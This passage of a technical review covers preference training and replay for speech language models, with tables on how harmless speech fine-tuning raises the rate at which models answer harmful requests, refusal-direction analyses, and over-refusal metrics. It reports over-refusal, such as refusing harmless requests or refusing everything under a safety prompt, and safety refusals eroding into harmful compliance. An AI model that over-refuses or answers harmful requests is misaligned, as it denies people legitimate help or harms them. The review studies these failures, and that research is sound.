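where πθ is the model in training, πref is a frozen reference model, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin m is positive if training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the reference. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), the reference is typically the model as it stood after SFT. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), for example, the trained model and the reference start with the same weights, and only the reference stays frozen.

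Suppose a user asks in writing for a camping checklist. The preferred answer is a bulleted list and the rejected answer is a long paragraph. The figures below are invented log-probabilities for the two complete answers.

| Model | List | Paragraph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| After speech SFT | −43 | −43 | 0 |
| After DPO | −42 | −50 | 8 |

Speech training has removed the backbone's preference for the list. If the speech-tuned model is the reference, DPO starts with m = 0 and a loss of 0.69. By the end, the list's log-probability has risen by 1 and the paragraph's has fallen by 7, so m = 0.1 × (1 + 7) = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37.

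The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the list had fallen to −45 and the paragraph to −53, the loss would still be 0.37, although the list would be only about a seventh as likely as before DPO. The lost probability would have gone to other answers, which might be worse than either. Adding a next-token loss on the preferred answer counters this. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* adds this loss, and *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the DPO and next-token losses.

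### Choosing the reference model

The same pair starts with m = 0.1 × (−3 − 3) = −0.6 and a loss of 1.04 when the original backbone is the reference. The gradient on a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.65 with the backbone reference and 0.50 with the speech-tuned one. The backbone reference therefore gives more weight to pairs on which speech training made the model worse.

However, training keeps widening the gap after the damage is repaired. Once the gap is back to 6, using the backbone as the reference gives m = 0, and the loss still pushes with a strength of 0.50. The gap would have to reach 14 to bring the loss down to 0.37. If the backbone has already been through preference training, this trains the model to hold the same preferences more strongly than the backbone ever did. A developer who only wants the old behaviour back would do better to train on the backbone's own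 answers or use a KL penalty, as described for ordinary text replay.

The speech-tuned reference has a different weakness. It takes the damaged model as the starting point, so the loss does nothing to restore lost behaviours that the preference pairs don't cover. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) started DPO from the model after its first SFT stage because the second stage had strengthened certain abilities at the expense of others.

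A backbone also can't serve as the reference for every pair, since it can't process a recording. The developer could give it a transcript instead, but that fails if the answers contain speech tokens the backbone has never learned. One solution is to use the backbone for text pairs and the speech-tuned model for speech pairs. This needs little extra memory, because the developer can compute the reference log-probabilities for a fixed set of pairs in advance and store two numbers per pair. No speech study seems to have compared these arrangements.

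### Three ways to use text preferences

The easiest option is to add only the preferred answers to the SFT mixture. This needs no extra stage and protects the model during speech training, but it discards the information in the rejected answers. In the camping example, SFT makes the list more likely without showing the model that the paragraph is worse. If the two answers share most of their wording, SFT may make both more likely. The most information is lost when the rejected answer is good apart from one fault, such as an invented fact. A preferred answer is also only known to be better than the rejected one, and may be worse than what the backbone would have written. Using the backbone's own answers avoids that problem.

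Preference training after speech SFT, on a mixture of text and speech pairs, uses the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. It can repair damage from SFT but can't prevent it. It takes more compute and effort, since each pair has two answers to process and someone has to judge them. Developers who lack the backbone's original pairs can sample new answers and rank them, or start from open data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, takes its DPO prompts from a filtered part of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which covers reasoning, code, instruction following, chat, mathematics and safety.

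Text pairs may be especially useful when speech pairs teach a preference that is wrong for writing. In the Japanese study's pairs, the preferred answers sound natural aloud and the rejected answers are in a written style. A model trained only on such pairs might stop writing lists for people who type. Text pairs with the opposite preference would teach it that the right style depends on whether the user spoke or typed. In text-only research, *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes something close to preference replay. Its DPO data include a second set of pairs, made from prompts in the model's earlier training data, to limit forgetting.

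The remaining option is to add an ordinary text loss to preference training or reinforcement learning. The historical source is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained to follow instructions and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their training maximised

E[r(x, y) − β log (πθ(y | x) / πSFT(y | x))] + γ E[log πθ(z)]

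Here r is the reward model's score for an answer y that the model has just written, πSFT is the model after SFT, and z is a passage from GPT-3's pre-training data. The last term is replay, weighted by γ. Without replay, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. The researchers called this an alignment tax and added replay to prevent it. Replay greatly reduced these losses, with little effect on how much people liked the answers. Raising β to keep the model closer to πSFT worked less well.

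In InstructGPT, preference training eroded what the model had learned in pre-training. Speech training may also erode the learned preferences, and adding a loss on general text does little to prevent this unless the text shows the preferred behaviour. General text also contains no rejected answers, so it is better suited to protecting knowledge and fluency during a preference stage than to replacing text preference pairs.

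Speech generation papers also use versions of this method. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) combines DPO with the pre-training loss on high-quality speech, and *EmpDPO* (2026) trains on 32 preference pairs and 64 replayed clips at each step. The replayed clips are two thirds of the examples if a pair counts as one, or half if its two recordings count separately. Both papers replay speech, so they show that the method is practical but not that it protects the model's behavior on text.

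### What speech developers have disclosed

Preference training came late to speech models. In November 2024, the survey *WavChat* (2024) called research on it for spoken dialogue models "virtually absent". Some models that take audio input and answer in text were exceptions. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) reports that Qwen2-Audio's developers used DPO and found that the model followed users' intentions more faithfully and made fewer mistakes on complex audio instructions. These findings don't show how DPO affected its responses to written requests.

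Much of the later work uses preference pairs built from spoken conversations. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, made more than 150,000 pairs for Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. An AI judge assessed the content and timing of Moshi's replies. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 165,700 pairs based on recorded telephone calls, with separate preferences for meaning, sound and emotion. Neither set trains the model to answer written prompts.

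Preference training can also interfere with speech output. *Step-Audio-AQAA* reports that applying DPO to every token left the text and audio of some answers mismatched. Its developers suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, so they left those tokens out of the loss. DPO then compares answers by their text, even when the model speaks them.

*Voxtral* (2025), from Mistral, gives scores before and after preference training. The model takes audio as input and answers in text, and its pre-training data included text to preserve its text abilities. Mistral tried DPO on fixed pairs and an online version, in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the better one. The reward model works only with text, so Mistral gave it a transcript in place of the recording. The same reward model could rank answers to written prompts,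 which would make text pairs easy to add, but Mistral doesn't say whether it added any.

For the larger model, Voxtral Small, online DPO raised the average grade for answers about recordings from 4.16 to 4.38 out of 5. WER on short English recordings also rose, from 6.31 to 6.50, and Mistral kept the SFT version as the default. For Voxtral Mini, the grade rose from 3.92 to 4.08 with almost no change in WER, and Mistral released the online DPO version.

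Mistral omits the other scores because the differences weren't significant, and doesn't list the tests. Its comparison of Voxtral with a text model provides little evidence about DPO. Voxtral Small performs about as well on text as its backbone, Mistral Small 3.1, but the default Small model has had no preference training. Voxtral Mini has a different backbone, which isn't in the comparison.

*JoyAI-Talker* is the clearest example of mixed preference training. After joint SFT, its developers had the model write several answers to each text or speech prompt, then used AI judges and automatic checks to select preference pairs. They never paired an answer to a spoken prompt with an answer to its written version, because the two differ systematically and they expected such pairs to produce too large a training signal. They then ran DPO on a mix of the text pairs and speech pairs.

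| Test | After joint SFT | After joint DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (%) | 77.58 | 80.23 |
| Graduate-level science, GPQA (%) | 60.04 | 64.51 |
| GSM8K (%) | 95.53 | 95.60 |
| IFEval (%) | 83.62 | 83.70 |
| IFBench (%) | 31.67 | 31.83 |
| Long texts, RULER (%) | 74.68 | 76.88 |
| Spoken questions, MMSU (%) | 82.40 | 84.65 |
| WER, LibriSpeech clean | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Translation, English to Chinese (CoVoST 2) | 51.29 | 50.37 |

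Scores rose on all 14 written tests, though only barely on GSM8K and the two instruction-following tests. The developers credit DPO with making the model obey constraints more strictly, but the instruction-following scores rose by only 0.08 and 0.16 points, which is too little to support that. The gains were this small even though the developers used separate judges for instruction following. Speech skills changed little, except that one translation score fell by about a point and the word error rate on GigaSpeech, a varied set of English recordings, fell from 10.25 to 9.39.

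These results show that a speech model can go through mixed preference training without losing text ability. It is unclear whether the text pairs were responsible, because there is no version trained on speech pairs alone, and the developers don't give the ratio of text to speech pairs. There are also no scores for the original backbone, so we can't tell how much of any earlier loss DPO recovered.

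Kong and colleagues' text-only reinforcement learning for Audex also lacks such a comparison. These developers have disclosed their training practices, but none of this work is a controlled test of preference replay.

### Indirect evidence from vision models

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same preference data in models that take images and text. The researchers attached an image encoder to Qwen2.5 backbones, trained the models on 3.2 million image-and-text examples, and then updated all the weights on 20,000 preference examples. One version learned from only the preferred answers through SFT, and the other learned from both the preferred and rejected answers through DPO. They then gave both versions text-only tests.

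| Test (%) | 0.5B, SFT | 0.5B, DPO | 1.5B, SFT | 1.5B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.7 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 45.8 | 45.3 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | 33.4 | 34.7 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

DPO did much better than SFT on MMLU and about equally well on the other tests. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the preference data include science and general questions that overlap with MMLU, while the math questions are mostly geometry and nothing in the data resembles HellaSwag. Overlap may explain why only MMLU differed, but it doesn't fully explain why DPO did better there, since the SFT version trained on the same questions and preferred answers.

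The learning rate is another possible reason. Song and colleagues found that DPO needed a much lower rate than SFT, and lower rates reduced forgetting in the text-only studies discussed earlier. They report no text scores from before the preference stage, so it is unclear whether SFT damaged the model's knowledge, DPO improved it, or both.

DPO did seem less disruptive in another of their experiments. When 80% of the training examples had unusually long answers or special reasoning markers, the SFT version's average on image tests fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the DPO version's stayed about the same. But with the other settings fixed, the DPO version's average fell from 61.4% with 60,000 examples to 54.7% with 150,000. These experiments give some reason to prefer DPO to SFT on the preferred answers alone, but they involved images rather than speech and didn't include replayed text pairs.

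### The missing experiment

No published speech study seems to have trained the same model with and without text preference pairs and then measured its behaviour on written prompts. A first step that takes little compute would be to measure how much of the backbone's learned preferences is lost in speech training. Researchers could take text preference pairs that the backbone never trained on and measure the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities before and after speech SFT. Because both models would score the same answers, differences in length would not distort the result. If the gaps hardly changed, there would be little reason to replay preference data.

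If they shrank, the main experiment could start from an OLMo model, because its developers publish their preference data, which would make exact replay possible. After joint SFT on speech and text, four copies of the model would train on the same speech pairs. The first would receive nothing else. The second would also receive text pairs, the third the preferred answers from those pairs as SFT examples, and the fourth general text with a next-token loss. The most important comparison for deciding whether the extra stage is worthwhile would be between the second and third copies, because only the second would learn from the rejected answers.

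Each of the four copies would need the same number of speech pairs, its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds. A further run could repeat the text-pair version with the backbone as the reference for text. The tests should include IFEval, WER and blind comparisons of written answers with the backbone's, because multiple-choice scores alone might not show the effect.

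## Whether surviving test scores show that alignment survived

A speech model can match its backbone on MMLU and GSM8K and still be a worse assistant. Those tests measure little of its aligned behaviour, which here means following instructions, refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, and doing all of this over several turns of a conversation. Over-refusal is refusing when a safe and useful answer exists. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, give the example of a model that won't explain how to "kill a python process" because it reacts to the word "kill". Refusal and over-refusal need to be measured together, since a model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request.

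### Why ability scores can hold steady

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by giving the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Speech training then teaches it to begin by repeating the question 90% of the time, and the letters share the remaining 10% in the old proportions, so A falls to 0.060 and B to 0.020. The usual MMLU scoring compares only the four letters. A still ranks first, so the score stays the same, even though a user would immediately notice the model repeating questions.

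GSM8K is scored only on the final number, so a model can fail to follow the requested length or style without losing points. Neither test includes harmful requests, so the model's refusal rate on them could also fall from 95% to zero without changing either score.

Good speech scores can be just as misleading. In *Speech-IFEval*, SALMONN transcribed speech with a WER of 2.64, close to the 2.49 of a dedicated speech recogniser. But it obeyed only 37% of instructions about the form of its output, against 74% for its backbone. Reducing the influence of its LoRA matrices to an eighth raised this to 68%, though WER rose to 11.07. Speech training had therefore mostly suppressed the ability to follow instructions rather than erasing it.

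### Instruction following after a speech adaptation

Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, tested a text model before and after teaching it to process speech, using the same written test items, prompts and scoring both times. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Training changed only the attention matrices in the first 24 of its 28 layers. The paper focused mainly on the adapter, which represents each slice of sound as a weighted average of 16 rows from the model's embedding table.

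| Written test (%) | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.35 | 69.14 | −4.22 |
| HellaSwag | 64.30 | 66.56 | +2.26 |
| GSM8K, any answer format | 69.45 | 69.52 | +0.08 |
| GSM8K, one required format | 8.11 | 68.69 | +60.58 |
| IFEval, instruction level | 79.62 | 68.71 | −10.91 |
| IFEval, prompt level | 71.35 | 59.33 | −12.01 |

The model lost about 14% of its instruction-level IFEval score and 6% of its MMLU score. It followed every instruction in 65 fewer of the 541 IFEval prompts. The embeddings and output layer stayed fixed, so a model can lose this much instruction following without any change to how it represents words.

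The training mixture apparently contained no text-only data. Hsu and colleagues list 960 hours of speech for transcription, about 53,000 recordings labelled with emotions, and 1.3 million reasoning questions converted to synthetic speech. An earlier version of their recipe included text-only replay, but they tested that version only on tasks with audio, so their results can't show how much replay would have helped. Replay might not have closed the gap between the two kinds of score, since Hsiao and colleagues' model kept its factual answers better than its IFEval score even with replay.

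The researchers acknowledge that this comparison has an important weakness, because the spoken reasoning questions included GSM8K and material from MMLU-Pro, so the model had been trained for two of the tests. Without that training, its MMLU and GSM8K scores might have fallen further and the contrast with IFEval might have been smaller. HellaSwag was not among the listed training sources, and the model's score on it rose, but it tests only whether a model can pick a plausible continuation.

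The two GSM8K rows show that the form of a model's answers can change a lot while its ability stays the same. The strict version accepts a number only after a particular marker, which the original model rarely used and the adapted model had learned from the training data. Learning the marker raised the strict score by 60 points, though the model was no better at mathematics. But IFEval requires many different forms, so a model with strong habits from a narrow set of speech tasks will probably do worse on it.

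This was a single run with one backbone, and the researchers did not test refusals.

### Refusals after training on harmless speech

The closest evidence on refusals comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned three speech models, Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, on harmless recordings. The main dataset, SD-QA, has 6,083 factual questions spoken in 11 English accents. They trained each model's backbone with LoRA and kept its speech encoder frozen.

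The researchers then played each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, all in a synthetic voice. A separate classifier labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The table gives the jailbreak success rate (JSR), the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, before and after fine-tuning on random samples of SD-QA.

| Model and test | Before | 25% of SD-QA | 50% | 75% |
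|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.7 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SafetyBench | 11.7 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SafetyBench | 3.4 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
| Kimi-Audio, SafetyBench | 14.2 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 25.5 |

JSR rose in every condition for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni gave one harmful answer to the 520 AdvBench requests before fine-tuning, and between 27 and 64 afterwards. This took little training, since a quarter of SD-QA amounts to only about 570 updates for either model. Roh and colleagues suggest that these models inherited their refusals from text training and that no spoken examples reinforced them. Every SD-QA question has an answer, so the fine-tuning data contains no examples of refusal.

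Kimi-Audio's results are harder to interpret. Its JSR changed little with the two smaller samples but rose sharply with the largest. Its learning rate was ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3, which may have made its training less stable. Each version also appears to have been trained only once.

Training on some harmless recordings, in which a person would see nothing suspicious, weakened refusals much more than training on a random sample. But when Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni trained on examples with written-out reasoning, AdvBench JSR rose by less than one point, and SafetyBench JSR fell. In some answers, the model started to comply and then corrected itself while reasoning. Knowing that a dataset is harmless therefore isn't enough to predict how it will affect refusals.

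Roh and colleagues tested one of the more damaged versions of each model on spoken BBH questions to check whether the models had become worse at everything. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% for Kimi-Audio and from 52.5% to 48.5% for Audio Flamingo 3, but rose from 59.5% to 60.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that the damage was mostly specific to safety.

That conclusion is convincing only for Qwen2.5-Omni. The questions come from four BBH tasks with two possible answers per question, and Hsu and colleagues calculate that always choosing the most frequent answer in each task would score 53.7%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored below that even before fine-tuning, so its result can't show that any ability survived. Kimi-Audio's lead over this baseline shrank from 10.0 points to 4.7. Qwen2.5-Omni kept its lead but gave many more harmful answers, a change that an ability score would not detect.

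### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal inside Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. At each layer, they averaged the model's internal state over the requests that the original model had refused, and subtracted the average over those it had answered. The difference is called the refusal direction. If r is this direction and h is the internal state for a request, then

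refusal signal = (h · r) / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The signal is large when the state points towards refusal. In both original models, it rose sharply in the late layers.

Fine-tuning on speech weakened the signal. In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal near the end of the network fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the data, and to about 8 after three quarters. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after a quarter of the data. The researchers conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but had stopped acting on that recognition.

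The researchers have only indirect evidence that the model could still recognise harmful requests. The encoder was frozen, so the backbone still received the same information about each recording, but they didn't test whether the fine-tuned backbone still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They also found that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored refusals, which would be difficult for a model that could no longer recognise harm. But they didn't test this instruction on harmless requests, so the model may have been refusing everything.

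The refusal signal also has limits. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers compared 519 refused requests with the only request the model had answered, so the direction depends heavily on that one example. In one comparison, the signal was slightly stronger after training on text than after training on speech (42 against 37), yet the text-trained version gave more harmful answers.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) found a similar mismatch across four models. Removing a refusal-related direction reduced the internal tendency to refuse by similar amounts in all four, but it turned most refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. Internal signals can help explain why refusals changed, but developers still need to check what the model writes.

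### The same content as text

The most interesting part of the study for replay is its comparison of speech and text. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on transcripts of recordings they had already used, keeping each model's LoRA settings and number of steps the same. They could not include Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. The recordings were a quarter of SD-QA, chosen because their wording was relatively close to that of harmful requests, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for random samples.

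Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings raised its AdvBench JSR from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on the transcripts lowered JSR to 2.1%. Both raised Qwen2.5-Omni's JSR, but the transcripts raised it more, from 0.2% to 16.4%, compared with 9.4% for the recordings. These tests used spoken harmful requests, so training on text alone changed how both models responded to speech.

The researchers attribute the difference to architecture. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's adapter places speech far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse, so training on text leaves refusals largely intact. Qwen2.5-Omni represents speech and text more similarly, so they expect training on text to disturb refusals in both. This is plausible, but the models also had different LoRA settings, and Qwen2.5-Omni's learning rate was five times higher. Comparing only these two models can't separate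 the effect of architecture from the effects of these training settings.

The model trained on no speech alongside the text version, so this was not replay. But the result suggests that adding harmless written questions and answers to the mixture may not protect refusals, and could even weaken them. The effect may differ between models, which is another reason to include safety examples.

### Safer data and a safety prompt

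Roh and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they selected the recordings that were furthest from harmful requests, judged either by their wording or by their sound. This worked well for Audio Flamingo 3, whose AdvBench JSR ended between 1.4% and 6.0%, below its original 7.7% in every condition. For Kimi-Audio, selecting by wording lowered AdvBench JSR to between 0.2% and 3.3%, but one sample selected by sound raised it to 21.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni ended between 1.7% and 10.8%, always above its original 0.2%. (Two of its SafetyBench results repeat the AdvBench figures exactly and don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 939, so they are probably errors.)

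The second remedy was a system prompt telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. It reduced JSR on AdvBench to zero for Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and to 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, it reduced JSR to 0.4% for Kimi-Audio and 5.9% for the other two. The researchers say they chose the versions with the highest JSR, but their results include a version of each model with a higher JSR than the one they chose.

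A system prompt is easy to add and seems effective against plainly worded harmful requests, but it may make the model refuse too much. When Yang and colleagues tested speech models with different system prompts, the safety prompt always produced the highest refusal rates on requests that were harmless in context, sometimes 100%. Roh and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from better judgement rather than from refusing more of everything.

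### How far the findings apply

The study didn't test any form of replay. It also started from models already trained on speech, so its results cover only the effects of further speech fine-tuning. A text backbone might lose more refusals when it first learns to process speech, because that stage usually involves far more training.

The same text-to-speech system voiced all the harmful requests. Real voices might produce different results, especially where the researchers selected training data by sound. The researchers did not test written harmful requests, so the fine-tuned models might have kept refusing people who typed, or might have become less safe with them too. All three models also used speech encoders from the Whisper family.

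Even with these limits, the study gives developers a good reason to test refusals after any speech fine-tuning. It found large increases in harmful answers after short training on ordinary questions, and for at least one model a general ability test did not reveal the increase.

### Measurements that a claim of retained alignment needs

A developer who claims that alignment survived needs evidence for each part of aligned behaviour, in both writing and speech.

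| Behaviour | Written tests | Spoken tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFEval, and questions under different system prompts | The same instructions spoken, and written instructions about recordings |
| Refusing harmful requests | Refusal rate and JSR on harmful requests | The same requests in several human and synthetic voices |
| Avoiding over-refusal | Harmless requests that look harmful | The same requests spoken, and requests that background sounds make harmless |
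| Keeping this up over several turns | Conversations with standing instructions, and harmful requests after harmless turns | The same conversations with some or all turns spoken |

The backbone should take the same written tests. For spoken tests, it can read a transcript instead, as in *Speech-IFEval*, which measures the change as

forgetting rate = (speech model's score − backbone's score) / backbone's score

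The smallest loss in that study was 3.6%, for DeSTA2, which was trained on answers written by its backbone. Two other models trained in a similar way, BLSP-emo and DiVA, lost about 18%. Training on the backbone's answers may help, but the resulting model still needs to be tested.

Refusal rates need more than one number. Yang and colleagues combine the share of harmful requests a model refuses, T, with the share of harmless ones it refuses, O:

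score = 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

The score is high only if the model both refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In the tests, Qwen2-Audio refused 17.8% of the harmless requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66.2%. Both models refused about 83% of the harmful requests, a figure calculated from their combined scores, so a test of harmful requests alone would have rated them about the same.

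The harmless recordings in *AOR-Bench* are unusual because their words sound harmful unless the model considers the background sounds. A model might refuse one because its judgement is poor or because it did not understand those sounds. Developers should therefore also test simpler requests that don't depend on background sounds, such as a spoken question about killing a Python process.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests for over-refusal with harmless written prompts, 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and counts both direct and indirect refusals. But *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal tests are nearly saturated for the six models it examined. A new model could score well on them and still refuse too many difficult but harmless requests.

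Developers should report JSR alongside the refusal rate because the two don't add up to 100%. A model that mishears a harmful request and gives an irrelevant answer has neither refused nor answered harmfully. Developers should also count the requests that only one of the two models refuses, because the backbone and the speech model could each refuse 475 of 500 harmful requests but not the same 475. Even a JSR of zero on 520 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% on similar requests.

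Tests over several turns can reveal problems that single-question tests miss. Suppose a system prompt asks for short answers, and a model has a 95% chance of obeying on each turn. If the turns are independent, it will obey throughout a five-turn conversation 77% of the time. If speech training lowers the chance per turn to 85%, that figure falls to 44%. The conversations should also switch between speech and text, since a model might stop following a typed instruction once the user starts speaking.

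The developer should run all these tests with the system prompt that users will get, and again without any safety instruction, to see whether the prompt is hiding damage. To show that replay preserved the behaviour, the developer also needs to train the same model on the same speech without replay and run the same tests on it.

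## Whether text safety data protect spoken requests

Written safety examples are easier to collect and check than recordings, so developers would save work if written examples also protected people who speak. The argument that they do has four premises:

- The replayed text contains refusals of harmful requests.
- Training on these refusals keeps the model refusing harmful written requests.
- A spoken request reaches the backbone in a form close enough to its written version to trigger the same refusal.
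- The speech examples in the mixture do not undo this.

A developer can check the first by reading the data, and experiments on text models support the second under some conditions. The other two are much less certain.

### Refusals in the replayed text

General chat data contain few harmful requests, and training on such data can weaken refusals. Roh and colleagues attribute this finding to Qi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered refusal rates. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect from OpenOrca, the dataset Wang, Li and colleagues used for distillation. A model trained on OpenOrca with one comparison method refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests. A method that constrains the internal representations behind refusals kept the rate at about 95%.

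A safety dataset may also contain fewer refusals than its name suggests. For example, the safe part of BeaverTails includes a refusal to help run an illegal gambling club, but also an ordinary answer about whether healthcare is free in the United States. Training on a random sample from such a dataset teaches the model to answer as well as to refuse.

### Safety examples in text fine-tuning

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, measured how much a few safety examples help keep a text model safe when it learns a harmless task. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, about 70 to 100 in total. The table gives each model's JSR in per cent, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

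| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Task and random Aegis examples | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Task and random BeaverTails examples | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| Task and selected Aegis examples | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| Task and selected BeaverTails examples | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Adding fewer than about a hundred random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, cut Llama's harmful answers by almost two thirds, while the same number from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, nearly tripled them. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models even less safe, so a higher proportion of safety data can't make up for poor quality. Accuracy on the tasks generally changed by no more than about two points.

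The selection method looks for refusals that the model lacks. It first averages the model's internal states over 100 refusals of harmful requests and over 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points, R and C, at each layer. The score of a request with its answer is

s = cos(h, R) − cos(h, C)

where h is the model's internal state at the end of the answer and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The method then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the dataset's refusal, averages over layers, and keeps the examples with the largest gaps.

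A simpler experiment supports the idea behind this. Zhang and colleagues divided Aegis requests into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful answers in all three models.

This complicates the case for self-generated replay, since the backbone's own refusals cover only requests it already refuses. When each model rewrote the datasets' original answers, JSR fell with BeaverTails (from 59.2% to 21.5% for Llama) but rose with Aegis (from 7.5% to 12.2% for Llama). A model's own answers seem better than poor safety data but worse than good safety data. Speech training also changes which requests a model refuses, so a developer could repeat the selection on a checkpoint partway through training.

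The benefit varied widely between tasks. Random Aegis examples lowered Mistral's JSR from 77.1% to 15.7% when the task was WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, but only from 67.5% to 66.7% when the task was translating paragraphs. This may be because a refusal is long compared with a WinoGrande answer but short compared with a translated paragraph, so safety data that make up 1% of examples can make up very different shares of the answer tokens. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, because its JSR after training on code fell from 20.7% to 3.2%. Still, transcripts and translations make up most of many speech mixtures, so 1% may not be enough.

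### Evidence from images

Research on vision models has directly tested whether written safety data protect another kind of input. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained two text backbones on images after filtering out unsafe examples, then compared several kinds of safety data. They measured over-refusal with the harmless questions in XSTest.

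| Model | JSR, written requests | JSR, requests with images | Harmless written questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, before image training | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| After image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Image safety examples mixed into image training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Image safety examples after image training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu 2, after image training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
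| Then text-only safety preference pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Then image safety preference pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The text-only pairs reduced harmful answers by more than a third on written requests but by only about 5% on requests with images. The image pairs reduced harmful answers to both kinds of request. The two sets of pairs had different content, and the image pairs did better even on written requests, so they may have been better data. But a difference in quality can't explain why the text-only pairs had so much more effect on written requests than on requests with images.

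Mixing image safety examples into the training of Llama 2 almost eliminated harmful answers to images but did little to reduce them for written requests. The examples protected mainly against the kind of input they contained. If the same is true of speech, replaying text safety data may do little to prevent harmful answers to spoken requests.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, asked which features of image safety data matter. They added 5,000 ordinary examples to VLGuard, a set of 2,000 training examples with images. Before training on this mixture, LLaVA-v1.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in one image test and all of those in another. Afterwards, it failed to refuse 0.2% in the first test and none in the second. Replacing the images with unrelated harmless ones made almost no difference in most models,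 and neither did replacing the detailed refusals with a single sentence.

They then replaced the answers to 2,000 harmless medical questions with refusals, and report that this also made the models much safer. They conclude that image training obscures refusals rather than erasing them. If so, training on a modest number of spoken requests paired with refusals might restore refusals of spoken requests, even if the examples cover few kinds of harm. But the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that had merely learned to apologise would score well. All their safety examples also included images, so the experiment doesn't show that text-only examples would be enough.

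Text safety data probably carry over less easily to images than to ordinary speech. Some of the image tests present a harmful request as a picture of a list with blank items for the model to fill in, which is unlike most written requests. A recording usually has a word-for-word transcript, and speech training teaches the model to connect the two.

### Evidence from speech

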